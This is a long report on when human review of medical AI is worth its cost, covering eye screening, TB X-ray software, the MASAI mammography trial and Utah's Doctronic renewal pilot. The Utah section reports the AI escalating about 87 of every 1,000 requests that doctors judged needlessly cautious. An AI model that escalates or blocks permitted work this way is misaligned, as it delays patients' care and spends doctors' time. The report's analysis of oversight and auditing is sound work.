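This was a simulation with 2015 prices and an early AI system, so the dollar figures are out of date. It covered one year and left out the cost of later treatment. Leigh and colleagues note that the researchers had a conflict of interest because of patents.

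The model also used the same sensitivity for all three approaches, so each found 89.9% of the patients with disease. It therefore assumed that graders who rechecked flagged images never cleared a sick patient by mistake, which makes h zero. The recheck could not help the other 10% of sick patients, because no human looked at images the AI had passed as healthy.

### How cheap a second reading must be

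The Singapore figures can be turned into a break-even price. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people screened have retinopathy that needs a specialist (an invented share). The AI correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 164 of the 900 healthy people. Graders then reread 254 people's images and remove 160 false alarms. If R is the cost of one reading and V the cost of one unnecessary visit, the check saves money when

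**160 × V > 254 × R**

Each reading must therefore cost less than 63% of the cost of an unnecessary visit. If an unnecessary visit costs $50, the programme can pay up to about $31 for each reading.

A more specific AI leaves graders less to correct. The only assumption that changes in the table is the AI's specificity. The middle value comes from the study that supported US approval of the eye-screening system AEYE, as reported by Nakayama and colleagues. The highest comes from Huang and colleagues' model.

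| AI's specificity | False alarms per 1,000 people screened | People whose images graders reread | False alarms removed | Highest price of a reading, as a share of the price of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81.8% | 164 | 254 | 160 | 63% |
| 91.4% | 77 | 167 | 74 | 44% |
| 98.5% | 14 | 103 | 10 | 10% |

At 98.5%, graders spend most of their time confirming disease in people who have it. At $50 per visit, they save the programme about $500 per 1,000 people screened, before subtracting their pay. If they wrongly cleared even one patient who then lost some sight, the loss would almost certainly exceed that saving.

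Not all later systems are near the bottom of the table. In the 18 economic studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, the AI's specificity ranged from 20% to 100%. Part of the variation is deliberate, since a programme can set the software to flag more people so that it misses fewer cases. One Chinese model in the review compared 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity, and the best value came from an AI with 96.9% sensitivity and only 80.3% specificity rather than from the most accurate one. A cheap human check makes such a cautious setting more affordable.

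Whether a human check pays depends on the price of a reading compared with the price of a visit. Cheaper computing makes no difference, because it lowers the cost of AI alone and of AI with a check by the same amount. Reading prices vary enormously. In the studies that Leigh and colleagues list, a human screening cost $1.70 in Thailand and $164 in Norway. The Thai model also used an AI with a specificity of 98%, close to the human graders' 98.6%, so a second reading would have removed few false alarms.

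Human grading can be very cheap. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) used AI to sort 88,363 retinal images from a long-running study in Guangzhou (*Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*). Human graders reread 8,975 of them, including every image the AI flagged, at 17 cents each. This cost $1,544, compared with an estimated $15,202 for grading them all. Neither figure includes the cost of the AI. In an earlier set of images from the same study, the graders overturned 289 of the AI's 480 positive results. In about a third of those 289, the AI mistook the effects of short-sightedness for diabetic damage.

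Such a reading costs 70 cents per person, at about four images each. It would pay for itself if an unnecessary visit cost more than about $7, even with an AI that is 98.5% specific.

The check also has to be fast. Leigh and colleagues describe emerging evidence that patients are more likely to see a specialist if they get the result while still at the clinic, where staff can explain it and arrange the referral. *Is Artificial Intelligence the Cost-Saving Lens to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* summarises a US model in which 59.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease followed the advice after automated screening, compared with 33.8% under usual practice. Leigh and colleagues give different figures for the same model, though the difference is in the same direction, and the two approaches differ in more than speed. Even so, a programme that sends flagged images away for a check that takes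 a day or two may lose some of the patients it has found, and w should include that loss.

### Why the rural China model gives a different answer

Huang and colleagues modeled 1,000 hypothetical patients over 35 years to compare AI screening with ophthalmologist screening in rural China. Grading cost $1.45 per patient with AI and $3.21 with an ophthalmologist. Over the 35 years, screening cost the health system $180 per patient with AI and $215 with ophthalmologists.

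This is consistent with the Singapore result, where AI alone was also cheaper than human graders. Huang and colleagues did not model AI followed by a human check, but their inputs suggest it would not have saved money.

Their AI had a specificity of 98.5%, or 15 false positives per 1,000 healthy people. The ophthalmologists had 94.7%, or 53. A follow-up examination cost about $2.20, less than an ophthalmologist's reading. Even with $2.30 for the patient's transport, an unnecessary visit cost only $4.50. At the 10% break-even, a reading could cost no more than about 43 cents. (A false alarm that led to laser treatment, at $347, would cost much more.)

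The specificity of 98.5% may be too optimistic. It came from a single study, which Wang, Shi and colleagues describe as covering 889 patients at one community hospital. Huang and colleagues also did not allow for images too poor to grade. If the AI were only as specific as the one in Singapore, a human reading would be worth paying for at up to $2.84. An ophthalmologist at $3.21 would still be too expensive, but a grader paid at the Guangzhou rate would be well worth the money.

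The health results are less convincing than the cost results. In the model, patients gained slightly more healthy life with AI than with ophthalmologists, even though the AI found 90.8% of disease and the ophthalmologists found 96%. Huang and colleagues do not explain why missing more disease would leave patients better off.

A small saving on grading can be a bad bargain. *Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a study from Shanghai, compared AI with manual grading of images sent from community clinics. Leigh and colleagues report that screening cost $9.60 with AI and $10.10 with human graders, but that the AI found only 80.5% of disease and the study concluded it was not cost-effective.

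If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, the AI saves $500 and misses about 20 patients whom the graders would have found, or around $26 saved for each missed patient. The study exaggerates the difference by assuming that human graders never make mistakes, but even much less accurate graders would be worth an extra 50 cents per person.

### When the alternative is no care

If no reviewer is available at an affordable price, the choice is between unreviewed AI and whatever care the patient would otherwise get, rather than between AI with and without a reviewer. The woman with a bladder infection at 2 a.m. would otherwise get no care until morning. A patient in a district without a radiologist may get an X-ray that nobody qualified can read.

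Let B be the benefit of a correct answer and H the harm of a wrong one, both compared with getting no answer at all. With *a* as the cost of the AI per case, unreviewed AI is better than no care when

**(1 − p) × B > p × H + a**

It is often easy for an AI to be better than no care. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, and the AI costs almost nothing, it only has to be wrong in fewer than one case in 11. A service with a doctor on duty would want to review an AI that made anywhere near that many serious errors.

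But this argument applies only if the patient would otherwise get no care. If she would have taken a bus to the next town to see a nurse, she loses that visit when the AI wrongly reassures her. H then includes the treatment she missed, which makes the case for unreviewed AI much weaker.

### Software in place of X-ray readers for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is the most important case in which officials have accepted AI without a human reader. *Bridging the analog divide* reports that 10.7 million people fell ill with it in 2024 and that about 78% of them received treatment. More than 60% of people with tuberculosis report no cough, so programmes that test only people who cough miss many of them. Chest X-rays can detect the disease in these people, but many of the worst-affected countries have too few staff who can read them.

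In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a way around this shortage. Where tuberculosis screening is advised, WHO says that software "may be used in place of human readers" for digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The software scores each image, and the programme sends everyone above a chosen score for further tests.

WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how an expert group reviewed independent evaluations of three software products, each set to find 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases. The accuracy of both software and human readers varied between settings, but the ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference. The group added that in many clinics the alternative to the software is a general practitioner without radiology training, who may read X-rays less well than the readers in those evaluations.

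WHO attached several conditions:

- The X-ray must be a digital image taken from the front or back, and the software is to look only for tuberculosis of the lungs.
- Other products must perform at least as well in outside tests as the three that the group examined.
- People who screen positive need a confirmatory test before they start treatment, as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) repeats from WHO's announcement.

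Much like Singapore's graders, the confirmatory test removes false alarms at moderate cost. No similar check protects the people whom the software wrongly clears. The software also cannot detect other lung diseases, so someone with lung cancer may get a low tuberculosis score and go home reassured. This matters more for patients who came to a clinic because they felt ill than for people whom a screening team approached.

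WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in its guidelines on tuberculosis and other illnesses, and approved six products that year, though none for children under 15. The recommendation remains conditional. *Beyond overall accuracy* notes that WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low and asks programmes to choose the cut-off score locally and keep monitoring the results. By March 2026, AI-assisted screening was running in more than 22 countries, according to the head of the Global Fund, which pays for tuberculosis programmes, quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026).

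Part of the uncertainty comes from how researchers count missed cases. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* points out that many studies tested people without symptoms only if their X-rays looked suspicious. These studies cannot show how many people with tuberculosis had X-rays that looked nearly normal.

Someone still has to judge where to set the cut-off score when software replaces the human reader. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila chose its score. The project began with a score that sent about the same share of people for sputum tests as its radiologists had (35%), and later raised it to reduce the number of tests. After the last increase, referrals per 1,000 people screened fell from 326 to fewer than 250, and confirmed cases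 fell from 49 to 42. The people screened in different months may have differed, but if the new score caused the change, the project avoided at least 76 tests and missed seven more people with tuberculosis for every 1,000 it screened.

### The objection that poor patients get a lower standard

Accepting unreviewed AI because there are no doctors could make the lack of doctors permanent. Once software reads the X-rays, a government has less reason to train or pay radiologists. Patients in rich countries may then keep a human check that patients in poor countries never get.

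Patients in poor countries may also get software that nobody has tested on people like them. In the nine eye screening studies that Nakayama and colleagues reviewed, 94% of the study populations came from high-income countries and none from low-income ones. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, by Carnimeo, reports that people in the Manila project had mixed views on whether the "high-tech" tools were reliable and wanted them to fit local health needs.

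The decision rule can reproduce the same inequality. If countries value a year of healthy life at their average output per person, as Huang and colleagues did, a country with a fifth of another's output per person assigns a fifth of the value to preventing the same missed diagnosis. A human check then meets the rule less often for its patients. Lower pay for reviewers offsets some of this, but scarce specialists may be expensive even in a poor country. In the Rwandan estimate, checking every AI answer cost far more than the AI itself.

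In a country short of radiologists, refusing the software leaves people with tuberculosis undiagnosed, and they may infect others while the government trains more staff. WHO's recommendation of the software also isn't limited to poor countries, and it rests on evidence that the software reads chest X-rays about as accurately as people do.

The reply is convincing for tuberculosis, because independent evaluators have measured the software's accuracy and a laboratory test follows every positive result. It is much weaker for an AI that recommends treatment directly, with no later test to catch its mistakes. In both cases, a shortage of doctors justifies unreviewed AI only while the shortage lasts. A health ministry that accepts the software for this reason should repeat the comparison once it has trained more people who could check the results.

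## Reviewing only the cases that need it

If a service handles both hay fever questions and changing moles, having doctors review every case wastes money, and having them review none endangers patients. Selective review is meant to send doctors only the cases where a check is worth its cost. In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) accept that human oversight of every AI output is not always practical or necessary. They propose guidelines that require more oversight when a mistake could do the patient more harm, and they would keep a human check on diagnosis, triage and treatment.

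### Scores, thresholds and random audits

Selective review usually works in three steps:

1. The AI produces its output and a score, which estimates how dangerous the case is or how likely the output is to be wrong.
2. Software compares the score with one or more thresholds. Low-scoring outputs go straight to the patient, one expert reviews those in the middle, and the highest-scoring cases get a fuller review, for instance by two experts.
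3. Experts audit a random sample of the outputs that went out unreviewed.

This saves work safely only if the errors are concentrated among the high scores. Let *g* be the share of the AI's consequential errors that fall in the cases experts review. With *p* as the AI's error rate and *d* as the reviewer's catch rate, the share of patients whom an error reaches is

**p × (1 − g × d)**

Under full review g is 1. If a service picked cases at random, g would equal f, the share of cases it reviews.

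Suppose again that 20 of every 1,000 drafts contain a consequential error, that the doctor catches 60% of the errors she sees, and that each review costs $8. If she reads only the 100 drafts with the highest scores, and these contain 16 of the 20 errors, she catches 9.6 errors on average for $800. Reading 100 random drafts would catch 1.2. Reading all 1,000 would catch 12 but cost $8,000, so the other 900 reviews catch only 2.4 more errors, at $3,000 per error. That is far too much to pay to catch an error on the hay fever question, but well worth paying to catch one about the mole.

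The audit is needed because a score can be wrong, and nobody otherwise looks at the low-scoring cases. In the example, the 900 unreviewed drafts still contain four errors. An audit of 500 such drafts would include about two errors on average, and a doctor who catches 60% of errors would find none in roughly one audit out of four.

As a rule of thumb, if an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. A clean audit of 500 cases therefore rules out rates above about 0.6%, provided the auditors miss nothing. Alan audits about 0.5% of Mo's replies at random. At that rate, a service with 10,000 replies a month would audit 50 of them, and a clean result would only rule out error rates above 6%. A small service should therefore audit a fixed number of cases rather than a fixed percentage.

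### How MASAI assigned women to one or two readers

The strongest evidence on selective review comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full group of 105,934 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Software randomly assigned each completed mammogram to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

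In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the images without them. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The program failed to score 0.7% of examinations, which then got standard double reading.

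A radiologist still read every examination and made every recall decision. The AI's score determined only whether a second radiologist also read the examination.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
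| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. This design could save at most about half, by using one reader instead of two. If every reading took equally long, the same radiologists could cover about 1.8 times as many women, but the trial did not measure reading time. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, assumes that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, the 36,886 readings saved by then amount to about 740 hours.

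The last row of the table comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the trial's main outcome because a count of detected cancers cannot show what screening missed.

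The trial's preset limit was 20% more interval cancers with AI than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading, but the 12% reduction could easily be chance. The evidence that screening detected a larger share of cancers with AI is firmer. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the double-reading group, a statistically significant difference.

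Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer one round earlier can spare a woman harsher treatment, but it harms her if the cancer would never have made her ill. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade form of early cancer, which is the most likely to be harmless.

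MASAI also used AI in two ways at once, to reduce the number of readers and to help the remaining reader with a score and, for higher-risk examinations, marks on the image. The trial cannot show what would happen if a service dropped the second reader without giving the first one this help. All the reading took place at one centre with one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

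### What a different threshold would have saved and missed

Lång and colleagues report that the radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations among women with a risk score of 10, one for every 212 at scores of 8 and 9, and one for about every 5,000 at scores of 1 to 7.

These counts can be used to estimate how other thresholds would have affected the 39,690 women in that analysis who had a score. The hours are based on an assumed rate of 50 readings an hour and exclude the meetings where radiologists discuss difficult cases.

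| Rule | Readings | Radiologist hours | Detected cancers that no radiologist would have read, out of 244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | 79,380 | 1,588 | 0 |
| MASAI's rule: one reader for scores 1–9, two for 10 | 42,565 | 851 | 0 |
| No reader for 1–7, one for 8–9, two for 10 | 12,101 | 242 | 6 |
| No reader for 1–9, two for 10 | 5,750 | 115 | 36 |

Leaving scores 1 to 7 unread would have saved 609 hours and missed six cancers. That is about 100 hours saved per missed cancer, or $12,000 if a radiologist costs $120 an hour. Extending the rule to scores 8 and 9 would have saved another 127 hours and missed 30 more cancers, or about four hours ($500) saved per missed cancer. A screening programme could reasonably debate the first step, especially if it has too few radiologists to screen everyone, but the second would save far too little time for the number of cancers missed.

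The programme might still have found some of these cancers. Radiologists recalled 114 women with scores of 1 to 9 because they had reported symptoms such as a lump, and a programme could keep recalling such women whatever their AI score. Besides taking radiologists' time, reading low-risk examinations also leads to false alarms. Of the 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 whom the radiologists recalled, 404 did not have cancer.

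Researchers do not always choose thresholds by weighing such losses. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists one simulation that left examinations with a score of 3 or below unread because this would exclude about half of all examinations. Another study took its threshold from a separate set of images. A workload target is easy to explain to hospital managers, but it can lead to very different numbers of missed cancers with a different AI or different patients.

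### When nobody reads the low-risk examinations

Unlike MASAI, the prospective Spanish study AITIC left low-risk examinations unread by any radiologist. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*), and their workload fell by 63.6%, according to the study summary published by France's Institut national du cancer. An earlier simulation, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, had suggested that AI could cut the workload by almost the same amount, 62.6%, if it cleared normal images and recalled suspicious ones by itself.

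Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, and the study did not show that the recall rate was no worse than with ordinary reading. A programme has to pay for the extra tests, as with the false alarms in eye screening, and more women wait anxiously for a result. About the same share of recalled women had cancer as before, so the extra recalls were not especially wasteful. The recall rate rose for ordinary digital mammograms but stayed stable for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

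Other programmes have had different results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, AI-assisted reading reduced radiologists' workload by 33.5% and recalls by about a fifth, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. In PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, concludes that improvements depend on the AI tool and how a programme integrates it. A hospital can't assume that another product will match MASAI's 44%.

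### CoDoC and learning when to defer

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how good the available clinicians are. In 2023, Google researchers proposed a method that does, called CoDoC (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*). It learns from past cases for which a hospital has the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, and it doesn't need the images.

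In simplified form, CoDoC compares the AI's record with the clinicians' record at each level of the score. If the AI was right in 70% of past cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and clinicians were right in 85%, CoDoC would send new cases in that range to a clinician. If the AI was right in 98% of cases with scores below 0.1 and clinicians in 96%, CoDoC would accept the AI's answer for new cases in that range. CoDoC sends a case that is hard for the AI to a clinician only if clinicians have done better on similar cases.

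On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. It also reduced false positives in tuberculosis screening with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These tests used stored data, so the results did not affect any patient's care.

The large screening studies since then have tested simpler rules based on the AI's score. A hospital can explain such a rule in a sentence, whereas CoDoC needs a good record of clinicians' past opinions and true outcomes, and must be retrained when the AI changes. CoDoC also cuts off the data it relies on, because clinicians stop reading the cases that the AI handles. Nobody can then tell whether clinicians would still do worse than the AI on those cases. Having clinicians continue to read a random sample of them would allow that comparison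 and also serve as an audit.

### Where selective review fails

The most dangerous errors are those the AI scores as low risk, because no reviewer sees them. Larsen and colleagues looked back at the mammograms of Norwegian women who later developed breast cancer, using the same version of Transpara as MASAI. AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers* reports that 39.4% of the interval cancers had a score of 10 at the previous screening. About six in ten therefore scored lower, and under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would have read those examinations. Some of these cancers were probably too small to see or had not yet formed, so not all of them are errors by the AI.

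High scores can be wrong too. Lång and colleagues report that the AI program placed 490 examinations in its highest-risk category. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. Automatically recalling everyone in that category would have brought back another 301 women for tests. A false alarm in selective review takes up an expert's time, which usually does much less harm than a missed case, but only if the expert feels free to dismiss the alarm.

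A poorly calibrated score can also change how many cases get reviewed. When a score is well calibrated, about one in ten of the cases it gives a 10% risk of error will contain an error. Transpara's makers had set it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% got one, so fewer women had a second reader than planned. The results were still good, but if scores ran low in another service because the tool underestimated risk, the drop in second readings would look like a welcome saving.

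A service can correct this by moving the threshold, but only if the scores still rank the riskiest cases highest. Chatbots are a particular concern because current language models do not reliably indicate their own uncertainty.

Scores may also be less accurate for patients or diseases that were rare in the AI's training data. MASAI found more cancers of most types with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, against 40 under double reading), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be chance, and a study of past images does not support the idea that lobular cancers get low scores. But Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study with a similar pattern, so detection of lobular cancers would be worth auditing. MASAI also did not record race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the scores work equally well across racial and ethnic groups. An overall audit can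 easily miss a failure that affects one patient in 50, so a service needs separate samples for groups it has reason to worry about.

Finally, selective review leaves reviewers with harder cases, which take longer. Suppose a doctor has 90 simple cases that take two minutes each and ten hard ones that take 12. Together they take five hours. If the AI handles the simple cases, she reviews 90% fewer cases but still needs two hours, so she saves only 60% of her time. A manager who scheduled by the old average of three minutes per case would give her half an hour for the remaining ten.

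A harder mix of cases can at least help a radiologist stay alert, since finding one cancer in every 14 examinations gives her reason to look closely. Radiologists reading MASAI's examinations with scores of 1 to 7 would find one about every 100 hours, and they could see the low score on the screen. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence the radiologists, partly so that they would raise fewer false alarms when the risk was low. They warn that good results could also make radiologists rely too much on the AI over time.

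### Using a second model as a first filter

A chatbot's answer comes without a score tested on years of screening data. Some services, including Alan and Grow Therapy, therefore use a second AI model to check the answers and send the doubtful ones to a person. If the second model flagged one draft in ten in the service with 300 patients a night, a doctor would have 30 drafts to review, which would take two hours instead of 20.

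How well a model's judgment matches a doctor's depends a good deal on what it is judging. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared physicians with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as graders of AI answers to health questions. Both judged whether an answer met criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as advising emergency care when the patient needed it. In five of seven subject areas, the model agreed with the physicians' judgments better than the average physician did.

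This is encouraging, and newer models may do better. But the graders had a written criterion to apply, which is easier than noticing an unexpected problem. An automatic checker in a live service has no such criterion and must work out what a good answer to each patient would contain. A checker can also match physicians' judgments closely and still miss the errors that physicians miss.

The larger problem is that two models may make the same mistake. Many models are trained on much of the same text, so both may treat outdated drug advice as correct if it is widespread. Both also lack any information missing from the conversation. If the first model's questions didn't cover pregnancy, the transcript given to the second model won't show that the patient is pregnant.

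*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used general tests rather than medical conversations, but its results suggest that buying the checker from another supplier gives only partial protection against shared errors.

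In the earlier example, the doctor reviewed 100 drafts containing 16 of the 20 errors and caught 9.6 of them. Suppose a second model chooses the 100 drafts and normally flags 80% of errors, but makes the same mistake as the first model in ten of the 20. It then flags only eight of the other ten, and the doctor catches 4.8. A third model that normally flags 80% of the remaining errors would flag more of those other ten, but if it also makes the ten shared mistakes, they still reach patients.

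A second model is therefore useful for finding slips, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, and for deciding which cases a doctor should read first. Its approval is a much weaker reason to release the rest unread. To find out how many shared errors it lets through, a service needs people to audit a random sample of the answers that both models passed, preferably without seeing either model's verdict.

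## Withdrawing review in stages: AI prescription renewal in Utah

A new AI service has no past cases from which to set a threshold or estimate an error rate. It can build that record by having doctors review every case at first, and fewer as results come in. Utah is trying this in a pilot, announced on 6 January 2026, with Doctronic, a New York company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. If the pilot goes as planned, the AI will eventually send most renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor reading them.

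### How a renewal works

The contract, published as the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), sets out each step. The patient creates a free account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name on the label matches hers and searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

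Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

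Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, a temporary fee that the company expects may fall, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A video visit with one of its doctors costs $39.

The AI can renew about 190 common medicines, including contraceptives, antidepressants and drugs for high blood pressure, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances (such as opioids and ADHD stimulants), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

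That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also calls for a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list.

### The legal waiver and the three stages

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the pilot needed a waiver. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI issued, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients keep their right to sue. The contract took effect in late October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Either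 side can end it at any time.

| Form of oversight | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Review after release | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Selective review | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from the contract. Becker's Hospital Review, citing a Politico report, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the contract counts 250 patients in total. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so counting each separately would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the middle stage as a 10% sample, but the contract requires doctors to review every case at that stage. The contract is the better evidence, although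 the state can amend the plan in writing.

The pilot still appears to be in its first stage. In July, the Associated Press reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found doctors still reviewing every case. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described the same review requirement in October.

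So either fewer than 250 patients have used the service in about nine months, or the state has continued the review beyond the required count. State officials have said the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the next stage begins. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no score the AI has to reach, so the decision to withdraw review depends on officials' judgment.

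### The five-month results

In May, the state published results for the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
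| Escalate (28%) | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Found the AI overcautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually considered the request unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

The 97% approval rate is biased in the AI's favor, because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned and so could only raise the rate. If the second doctor had reviewed every recommendation and, like the first, questioned 9% of them, including the 3% that neither approved, at least one doctor would have questioned 15%.

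Officials told the licensing board that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). That is a sensible standard for judgments on which doctors differ, but both doctors in the pilot judged information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they could agree with each other and both be wrong.

Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the sample covered 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 86% to 94%.

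About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its AI disagreed with doctors, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit, though officials think the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because a doctor had authorised every renewal, these results are reassuring about the AI and its reviewers together, but the absence of incidents is weak evidence about what the AI would do alone.

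### How much doctors' time withdrawal would save

The five-month percentages can be used to estimate how many requests one doctor's decision would cover at each stage.

| What doctors look at | Decisions per 1,000 requests | Requests covered per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every request, before or after release | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Escalated cases and 10% of renewals | 352 | 2.8 |
| Escalated cases and 5% of renewals | 316 | 3.2 |
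| Escalated cases only | 280 | 3.6 |
| Escalated cases only, without the overcautious ones | 193 | 5.2 |

Moving review from before release to after it saves doctors no time. It only lets patients have their medicine sooner, and for renewals this gain is usually small. Most of the time the AI saves comes from removing the need for an appointment. Officials say a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for one, while the AI can handle a request in minutes. A patient who asks for a renewal at 2 a.m. and has it approved by a doctor at 9 a.m. still gets it weeks earlier than if she had waited for an appointment, and the delay matters only if she has already run out. The main reason to withdraw review from renewals is therefore to save doctors' time and its cost.

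Selective review leaves doctors with the cases that take longer, so it would save less time than it appears from the table. If a routine review takes two minutes and an escalated case takes six (invented figures), 1,000 requests would take doctors 52 hours under full review and 28 hours if they saw only escalations. The same doctors could then cover 1.9 times as many requests, rather than 3.6 times as many.

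At $2 a minute, full review would cost $6.24 per request, more than the $4 fee. Handling escalations and reviewing a 10% sample would cost $3.65. If the fee has to cover escalated cases too, Doctronic would lose money on every request until the state allowed selective review, and would then have only 35 cents per request left for all other costs.

Making the AI less overcautious would reduce the need for human review. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The share of renewals sent to doctors would fall from 28% to about 19% only if the AI stopped the unnecessary escalations and kept all the others. A simpler change, such as accepting more risk in every case, would also let through some renewals that doctors had wanted to see. State officials called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome"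 in a new system and said they were in no hurry to reduce it.

### What 250 cases without an error can prove

Suppose doctors review the first 250 cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and one error does not make another more likely, the chance that *n* cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

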